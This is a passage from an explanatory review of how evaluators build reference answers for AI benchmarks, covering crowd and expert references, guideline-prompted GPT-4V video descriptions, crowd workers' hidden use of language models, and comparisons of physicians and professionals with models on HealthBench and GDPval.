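The crowd work cost under $1,500, and the professional translations for the formula would have cost roughly another $1,000. One professional translation of every sentence would cost about $10,800 at the researchers' price of 30 cents a word, so the method saves about three quarters of that amount. Zaidan and Callison-Burch report a saving of more than a factor of ten, which is consistent with comparing the method to all four professional translations instead of one.

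BLEU fell to 34.9 without any professional translations to set the weights, but only to 38.7 when the researchers used edits of just the top-ranked translation of each sentence. Limiting the editing this way would cut its cost from about $450 to $134 or less. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several translations, ranking them, and editing only the best.

Selection works only if someone has written a good answer. In VizWiz, a ranking step might have picked the list of spices that lost the vote to "unanswerable", but it couldn't have added details that no worker mentioned.

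### Correcting a human draft

Post-editing means correcting an existing draft instead of writing a new one. Zouhar and Bojar tested it on their four grades of Czech reference translation. Lay people who knew both languages, translation students and professional translators made the corrections. The table gives the average correlation between six metrics and human ratings, before and after editing.

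| Original reference | Unedited | Lay editors | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agency 1 | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.139 | 0.154 |
| Ordinary agency 2 | 0.141 | 0.153 | 0.146 | 0.152 |
| Higher-quality agency | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.155 | 0.159 |
| Translation scholars | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.144 | 0.149 |

Lay editors improved all four sets of references. They did about as well as professionals on the second set and better on the two most expensive ones. The students had more training than the lay editors but helped less on every set, and they made the scholars' references slightly worse.

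Zouhar and Bojar don't explain this order. Only 11 people did the editing, so a few careful lay editors could account for it. Trained editors may also have restructured more sentences, which can make a reference less useful for scoring single sentences.

The gains are small. Lay editors typically produced a gain of 0.011, which means that the metrics put five or six more pairs of translations per thousand in the right order. The largest gain, 0.025, came when professionals edited the weakest references, making them as good as the higher-quality agency's unedited ones by this measure. Further editing may have helped partly by making the weakest references less like the output of the competing system they were largely based on.

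People can also make references by correcting the output of the system that researchers want to test. Each difference between the output and the corrected version then marks an error, and Zouhar and Bojar cite earlier work in which this made BLEU more accurate. But each new system needs its own corrections, so researchers can't reuse the references.

For photo questions, editors would need to see the photo to correct anything more than the grammar.

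### Giving a model the experts' guidelines

Professional describers have put much of what they know into written guidelines. *VideoA11y* (Li, Padmanabhuni and colleagues, 2025) collected 154 video description rules from Netflix, the British regulator Ofcom, Media Access Canada and the Described and Captioned Media Program. It then removed duplicates and rules that a model couldn't follow from a prompt, such as those about the narrator's voice. The remaining 42 rules include starting with the general context, describing only what a sighted viewer can see, and not guessing a person's race or gender.

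Software first picks the frames where the picture changes most. GPT-4V then receives those frames, the 42 rules and, usually, a short description that a novice wrote for an older dataset. It uses them to write an improved description.

In the main test, 150 sighted Mechanical Turk workers watched two videos each and rated five descriptions of each video for descriptiveness, objectivity, accuracy and clarity. The novice wrote one description, and GPT-4V wrote the other four, with or without the rules and with or without the novice's text.

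Both versions that followed the guidelines beat the other three descriptions on all four qualities. Without the guidelines, GPT-4V got about the same ratings as the novices, except that it was more descriptive when it worked from the frames alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from the guidelines.

The novice's text contributed less to the ratings. In an earlier test with 150 other raters, adding it improved GPT-4V's average scores only by amounts that could be due to chance. However, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4V invented actions or details less often when it had a human description.

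The researchers next compared GPT-4V with four members of their team who followed the same rules. The team members described 47 YouTube videos, and 47 sighted workers rated the results. GPT-4V's descriptions had higher average ratings on all four qualities, but only the difference in clarity was statistically significant. The descriptions were similar in length (131 words for GPT-4V and 140 for the team), so length probably doesn't explain the result.

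Seven professional describers then judged the same pairs and preferred GPT-4V's description for 33 of the 47 videos. They found some of the human descriptions bland or too literal. Three couldn't tell which descriptions came from a model, and the other four guessed wrong. The human version was notably longer in half of the 14 cases where they preferred it.

The professionals in this study judged descriptions but didn't write any. The "trained" writers were accessibility researchers, so the study doesn't show how GPT-4V would compare with someone who describes video for a living.

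Finally, 40 blind and low-vision people compared GPT-4V's descriptions with the novices' and chose GPT-4V's in 180 of 200 comparisons. They rated the accuracy of GPT-4V's descriptions at 8.1 out of 10 and the novices' at 5.6, but they could check only some statements against the soundtrack, and not visual details such as the color of a shirt. The test didn't include the team's descriptions. In the dataset that supplied the videos, GPT-4V's descriptions average 52 words and the novices' 20, so much of the preference may be for detail, as in the first VizWiz-LF survey.

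### Having experts criticize a model's draft

Guidelines work best in fields that already have them in writing. Where good practice is mostly unwritten, experts can react to drafts instead. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) tried this in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* with 520 questions about public companies, such as how a firm's strategy has changed.

Three chatbots with web access drafted an answer to each question. Finance professionals compared the drafts, voted for the best, and wrote what they liked about it and what they would change. In total, 411 people wrote 3,853 critiques. A language model then revised the drafts in two ways: once by following the written critiques, and once when it was given only the winning choice and had to infer the reasons for it.

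Another 100 professionals rated the winning draft and its two revisions for 50 of the questions, without knowing which was which. The original draft averaged 6.87 out of 10, the revision based on critiques 7.33, and the one based on votes 7.29. Both gains are statistically significant, but the difference between the revisions is not. On average, the experts' written comments added little to their votes, perhaps because about a third of their suggestions for improvement were blank or at most five words long.

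Revision didn't always help. The original draft had the highest average rating on 18 of the 50 questions. Weak drafts gained up to four points, while drafts rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Ling and colleagues attribute this loss to unnecessary restructuring.

Regression to the mean probably explains part of this pattern. Unusually high or low measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Each average came from about ten ratings, and a draft that scored above 9 probably had some generous raters, so an equally good revision would tend to score lower.

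A critique took two or three minutes, so a question with seven critiques needed roughly 15 to 20 minutes of expert time, compared with an estimated two to four hours to write an answer. However, the researchers didn't collect expert-written answers for comparison, so the study shows that the revised answers improve on a chatbot's draft, but not that they reach near-expert quality.

The 50 questions were also those on which the first group of experts had agreed most, and many participants were business professionals without deep knowledge of the topic. They judged how useful an answer seemed, so they might not have noticed any false statements the model added while revising. Ling and colleagues advise against relying on the method for precise facts or numbers without further checks.

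### What references inherit from a model

References drafted by a model can favor other models that write like it. Li and colleagues used GPT-4V's descriptions as references to test other models, including one they had trained on 32,000 similar descriptions. The table compares this model with the same model without that training, when both received the 42 rules.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
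|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 5.3 | 14.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 23.5 | 31.5 |
| Accuracy, rated by GPT-4o (1–5) | 2.94 | 3.06 |

BLEU more than doubled while rated accuracy barely changed, so the model probably learned GPT-4V's phrasing much more than it learned to recognize what was in a video. The accuracy rating also depends on GPT-4V, because GPT-4o compared the model's text with GPT-4V's without access to the video.

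Newer models see better than GPT-4V did, but perception is still a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

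The percentages are approximate because a language model assigned these causes, although a second model found almost the same share of perception errors. The researchers also chose questions that some model had already failed, so perception may cause a smaller share of errors on ordinary photos.

A second model may not catch these errors in the first model's draft, because different models often fail on the same question. On one question about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes, though they did far better on three close variants. If the model that drafts a reference and the model being tested miscount objects in the same way, the wrong answer gets full marks.

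More reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered all four variants of a question correctly on repeated tries. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its score from 55% to 98% on math and other rule-based tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

People had the opposite strengths to the models. On a larger set of candidate questions, they were most accurate on vision and least accurate on math and rule-based tasks. Counting objects and reading text in images were among their easiest tasks and the models' hardest. A crowd worker with no experience writing descriptions could therefore be well suited to checking the counts, positions and printed words in a model's draft. The worker should record those details from the photo before reading the draft, since people who see a system's answer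 first tend to accept it.

### Crowd workers who use models themselves

Crowd workers may also use a model to write their references. Before chatbots existed, Zaidan and Callison-Burch suspected that workers in their first round had pasted the Urdu into translation software, so they showed the text as images in the second round. The quality improved significantly. This method is much less effective now that models can read images.

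Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how often crowd workers used language models. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarize a medical abstract and trained a program to tell older human summaries from ChatGPT's. It classified 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries as model-written, depending on the confidence required. As a check, they also recorded typing and pasting, and the program classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

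A follow-up a month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that workers on Prolific used language models for about a third of 168 summaries. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) reports a marked rise in AI-generated answers after 2022, based on seven online surveys.

More recent results vary greatly by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of model use, mainly copying and pasting. They suspected it in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, although all participants had approval rates above 98%. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that a person writes their own answers.

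There is no ground truth to check the estimates against. Detection may miss people who retype a model's answer and flag people who paste their own notes. The lower figure on Prolific in 2025 also doesn't prove that model use there had fallen since 2023, because a summary is easier to hand to a model than a personal opinion.

Asking people not to use AI may help on some platforms. When Xu and Malkin did so with 50 Prolific participants, they found no suspected use. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting instead, and the quality of the answers fell.

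*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed model-written answers. More were probably affected, because some researchers may not have looked for such answers or may have missed them. The most common clues were a style typical of AI and unusually fast work, neither of which is proof. Most of the 44 removed the suspect answers, but six said they had kept some without any special treatment.

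Workers' use of models can also undermine the selection of crowd answers. Zaidan and Callison-Burch treated similarity to other workers' translations as a sign of quality, reasoning that there are more ways to be wrong than right. If three of four workers paste text from the same model, their answers will agree even where the model is wrong, and selecting by similarity may reject the one answer that a person wrote. Researchers should therefore check the paste records and compare the answers with what popular models write for the same question before selecting any.

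## Expert mistakes, and models that outperform the experts

Experts make mistakes too, and some of their answers are worse than the crowd's. Some examples are among the 160 VizWiz-LF questions on which expert describers and crowd workers disagreed. The describers answered 99 that the crowd majority had labeled unanswerable, and did not answer 61 that the crowd had answered.

That leaves 73% agreement, the figure Huh and colleagues give in their accuracy table, though not in their text. If the describers had declined the same number of questions at random, they would have matched the crowd 54% of the time, so the agreement is only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42.

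The counts also depend on how declining is defined. Huh and colleagues treated an answer as declining if GPT-4 had labeled any sentence in it as an admission of failure, even if the describer then made a good guess. By their breakdown of functional roles, about 143 of the describers' responses to the 230 "unanswerable" questions contained some kind of answer, 44 more than the 99.

In the same breakdown, describers admitted failure on only 6% of answerable questions, which would be 22 questions instead of 61. The 61 is probably right because, unlike the 6%, it fits the accuracy table.

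### How voting hides correct answers

Huh and colleagues found that describers often answered a question labeled "unanswerable" when a few crowd workers had also answered it but were outvoted. Workers who answered used their own words, which split their votes, while workers who gave up all entered one of two fixed labels. For a photo of a chicken hot pot, "unsuitable" won with three votes out of ten.

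Votes also split when workers named the same things in different words. Asked about the spice cabinet, one worker typed "celery salt oregano season salt mrs dash" and another typed "celery salt oregano mrs dash seasoned salt". Both list the same four products, but a program that compares text counts them as different answers. The describer listed those four, added black pepper and a tea bag, and warned that other jars had no visible label.

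A two-step vote would avoid some of these losses. Researchers would first check whether most workers gave an answer and, if so, choose the most common one. Huh and colleagues print seven of the crowd's responses to the photo of the pink Avon bottle. Three are "unsuitable" and four name something, including two that say "lotion". A two-step vote among those seven would choose "lotion". That might still be wrong, since the describer could read the brand but didn't say what was in the bottle.

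The voting rule may be one reason the crowd labeled 38% of these questions unanswerable. In the full VizWiz dataset, at least half the workers chose one of the two labels for only 28.6% of questions. VizWiz-LF also has equal numbers of each question type, which could explain some of the difference.

### What the describers didn't know

Describers left 61 questions unanswered, which Huh and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar objects. In one example, someone asked, "What is this and how can I find it?" Two of the seven printed crowd responses were "dog toy", and others included "cat toy" and "purple dog pull". The describer was "not quite sure" what the object was, and called it a trinket of purple crochet material with a ball on top and a loop at the bottom.

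Experience in describing photos doesn't help much in recognizing a particular toy, tool or package, but familiarity with the object might. Ten crowd workers are more likely than one describer to include someone who recognizes it. The describer's answer could still help the person holding the object, who might recognize it from the description.

Caution may have been justified in some of the 61. For the blurry photo of shoes, three of the seven printed responses were "vans" and two were "keds", so at least two workers named the wrong brand. The describer couldn't see a label and declined to guess.

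### Why GPT-4V scored higher than the describers

The GPT-4 judge scored the describers below GPT-4V when it used the crowd's references. The describers scored 0.71 and GPT-4V 0.76 in the comparison of 360 answers, a gap that could easily be chance, and they scored 0.60 and 0.68 respectively on all 600 questions.

A rough calculation suggests where the larger gap came from. It assumes that an answer got one point for declining a question the crowd had labeled unanswerable, and none when it disagreed with the crowd about whether a question was answerable.

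| Estimated points out of 600 | Describers | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| For declining questions the crowd labeled unanswerable | 131 | 189 |
| For answering the other questions | 229 | 219 |
| Total | 360 | 408 |

On these assumptions, the describers earned slightly more points than GPT-4V from the questions they answered. GPT-4V led overall only because it declined more questions, 47% of the total compared with 32% for the describers.

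GPT-4V may not have deserved those points, because the describers' 99 answers are evidence that many of the crowd's labels were wrong. The judge couldn't check the labels because it had no access to the photos. It may also have favored GPT-4V's wording, since the two models are closely related. The scores don't show whether the describers or GPT-4V gave better answers. To find out, sighted people would have to check both sets of answers against the photos, starting with the 160 disputed questions.

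### Professional translations that editors changed

Professional translations used as references can also look faulty. Potet, Esperança-Rodier and colleagues (2012), in *Collection of a Large Database of French-English SMT Output Corrections*, paid Mechanical Turk workers 15 cents a sentence to correct English translations of French news. Most of the translations came from a machine, but 1,500 were professional references from a standard test set. Workers had to make as few changes as possible, include every idea in the French sentence and add no others. The workers judged that 72% of the professional references needed correction.

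The 72% is not an error rate, because the professionals had translated whole articles while the editors saw one sentence at a time. For example, one reference reads, "The French malaise has nothing to do with any of them." The French sentence says that certain reforms didn't cause the malaise, and the editor replaced "them" with "these reforms". The previous sentence in the article probably mentioned the reforms, so the professional's version would have been clear in context.

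Another edit made a reference less informative. The professional had written, "But what do solidarity and subsidiarity really mean?" The editor changed this to a question about "these two principles", which is closer to the French but less helpful to someone reading the sentence alone.

The crowd editors were also more inclined to make changes than a professional was. A professional translator who corrected similar machine output for another project left 13% of the sentences unchanged, while the crowd left only 5.5% of the same set unchanged. In 111 cases where both had started from the same machine translation and produced different corrections, the crowd's version was judged better in 26%, the professional's in 6%, and neither in the rest. But a former professional editor checked 311 of the crowd's corrections of machine output and found a serious error in 19%, so not every change the crowd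 made can be counted as a professional's mistake.

Potet and colleagues conclude that translations of whole articles are poorly suited to testing systems that translate one sentence at a time. Good professional work can be a poor reference if the professional was doing a different task from the model.

### What a second expert adds

Even when an expert makes no mistakes, someone else might have chosen different details. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that what a describer includes is subjective and that their choice of describers could affect the results. If each question has only one reference answer, a model can lose points just because it emphasizes different details from the person who wrote that answer.

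A second describer would help separate essential details from optional ones. If both mention the name "Blistex" on the tube and only one mentions the color, the name is probably more important. A second answer also makes omissions less likely. If each describer has an 80% chance of including an important detail, two working independently would both miss it only 4% of the time.

Adding a second describer helps less when both face the same obstacle. One describer failed to answer 61 of 370 questions, or 16%. If a second failed independently at the same rate, both would fail on only about 10 questions. The real number would be higher, because a blurry label is hard for both to read.

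Two experts may also disagree without either being clearly wrong. OpenAI has published 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians judged whether an AI system's answer to a health question met a particular criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, compares each physician's verdicts with those of the others and reports an F1 score of 0.672, weighting "met" and "not met" equally. Perfect agreement would score 1, and random verdicts in the right proportions would score about 0.5.

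A language model, Gemma-4-31B, matched the physicians' verdicts slightly better than they matched one another's, at 0.698. It could do this without knowing more medicine. Each physician sometimes departs from the most common verdict, so a grader that reliably gives that verdict will agree with individual physicians more often than they agree among themselves.

When money is short, a second expert can review the first one's answer instead of writing a new one. A reviewer can catch a misread label or a missing caveat, but is less likely to notice that the question could be answered differently. In VizWiz-LF, a one-minute review of every answer would have cost about a quarter as much as a second full set of answers.

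### Why a better answer can get a lower score

A reference-based score measures how similar an answer is to the reference. Similarity is a reasonable substitute for quality while models are much worse than the expert who wrote the reference, because a model's answers usually become more like the expert's as it improves. Once a model is better than the expert, further improvement can make its answers less like the reference.

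Suppose an expert answers 100 short factual questions and gets 10 wrong. Model A answers all 100 correctly. It matches the 90 correct references and scores 90%. Model B gets eight questions wrong. On six of them, it gives the same wrong answer as the expert, and on the other two the expert is right. Model B therefore matches 88 correct references and six incorrect ones, and scores 94%. Sharing six of the expert's mistakes gives Model B a higher score than Model A, even though it is less accurate.

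If Model B's mistakes were unrelated to the expert's, it would match fewer references than Model A, and the ranking would be correct. But no model could score above 90% without repeating some of the expert's errors. Shared errors are plausible, since models learn from text written by people with the same misconceptions as the experts.

Omissions cause the same problem in long answers. If an expert mentions six of eight useful facts, a model that mentions all eight gets no credit for the other two and may lose points for them. The describers had the same problem when their fuller answers scored below Gemini's on ROUGE against the crowd's short references.

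### Physicians compared with models

Medicine is one field where models now outperform the experts who help test them. OpenAI built its HealthBench test in 2025 with 262 physicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It has 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria. A model can score higher than a physician because GPT-4.1 checks each answer against the criteria for that conversation, not against a physician's answer.

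OpenAI also had physicians write answers. With models from September 2024, physicians who edited a model's answer improved it, while physicians who wrote without a model's answer got the lowest scores. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians' answers. OpenAI noted that physicians don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot, so the task may have suited the models better.

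The newer HealthBench Professional covers questions that clinicians ask about their work. It has 525 cases, each with its own criteria written by physicians, and the score is adjusted for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026), which matters because a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The physicians who wrote answers for comparison had unlimited time and internet access. The table combines their score, from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, with later results from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra*.

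| Source of the answers | HealthBench Professional score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 60.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 63.4 |

The cases were not chosen to favor models. About a third came from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership.

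Small differences between models in the table may not mean much, because such scores depend on the grader. When *MeditronFO* regraded one model on the original HealthBench with Gemma-4-31B, the model scored 6.9 points higher than in OpenAI's published result, and 11.6 points higher on a set of hard cases. The gap of almost 20 points between GPT-6 Astra and the physicians is larger than either of these differences.

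Physicians scored only 43.7 on criteria that other physicians had written. One possible reason is that it's easier to list everything a good answer could contain than to include it all in one reply. A physician writing to a colleague may also leave out things the colleague already knows, even if the criteria include them.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing answers directly. Physicians wrote answers to typical health conversations, again with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion, including accuracy and communication, and found it less likely to miss a warning sign or fail to ask for needed information. The physicians' lower scores on HealthBench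 therefore probably reflect more than an unfamiliar format. Both tests cover written advice, so they don't show how models would compare with physicians who can examine a patient.

### Professionals compared with models

OpenAI's *GDPval* test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience created its 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. In one, a concierge at a golf club has to write a procedure for handling reservations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

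For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with the human expert's, without being told which was which. Because they judged which work was better, a model could win by doing the task differently from the expert. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. A 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* gave a best result of about 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

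Disagreement among graders limits how much higher this number can go. Patwardhan and colleagues found that human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each grader has the same chance *p* of finding it. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71

This gives *p* ≈ 0.82, so even a model that always did better work than the expert would win only about 82% of comparisons. GPT-5.5's 84.9% is already around that level, although it includes ties. Graders may also agree more often now, because large differences in quality are easier to see than small ones.

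GPT-4V's video descriptions compared well with those of trained writers in the VideoA11y study, but these results don't show that models describe photos better than professional describers do. Models still make many of their mistakes in counting objects and judging positions, so a describer who checks those details carefully may write a more accurate reference.

### Testing models that are better than the experts

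Researchers can keep a comparison useful by replacing the human expert with a stronger baseline. Patwardhan and colleagues suggested using better and better models, and the testing company Artificial Analysis now does something similar. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares different models' work on GDPval tasks and converts the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The benchmark fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating, 1866.

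On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 266 points means an expected score of about 82% against the lower-rated model:

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−266/400</sup>) ≈ 0.82

Such a scale can still distinguish between models long after they have all surpassed the professionals. But no professional has a rating on it, so it can't measure how far ahead of people the models are. OpenAI also switched to Elo ratings in its results table for GPT-5.6, after reporting wins and ties against professionals for GPT-5.5.

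Another reason to use models as opponents and graders is that they save expert time. For each model, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine human comparisons on each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons. Each took over an hour on average, so testing one model could take about 2,000 hours of expert time if graders handled each comparison separately. Producing the expert work for all 220 tasks, at seven hours per task, would take about 1,540 hours. The paper's automated grader is much cheaper and agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

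Criteria written by experts, as in HealthBench, leave models more room to score above any single expert's answer. But a model still gets no credit for a correct point that none of the physicians thought to include. Experts can reduce this problem by reading the best models' answers and adding criteria for good points they had missed. They can also improve reference answers by adopting a model's text where it is better than the professional's, as in the RAVEL study.

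References for plain facts can stay useful for longer if someone verifies them independently. If the person describing a blurry photo can't identify the shoes in it, they could ask the owner for the brand or look for a clearer picture. Once the brand is confirmed, the reference is correct however good the models become. Evaluators can still use it to catch a model that names the wrong shoes, though not to judge which of two correct answers is more helpful.
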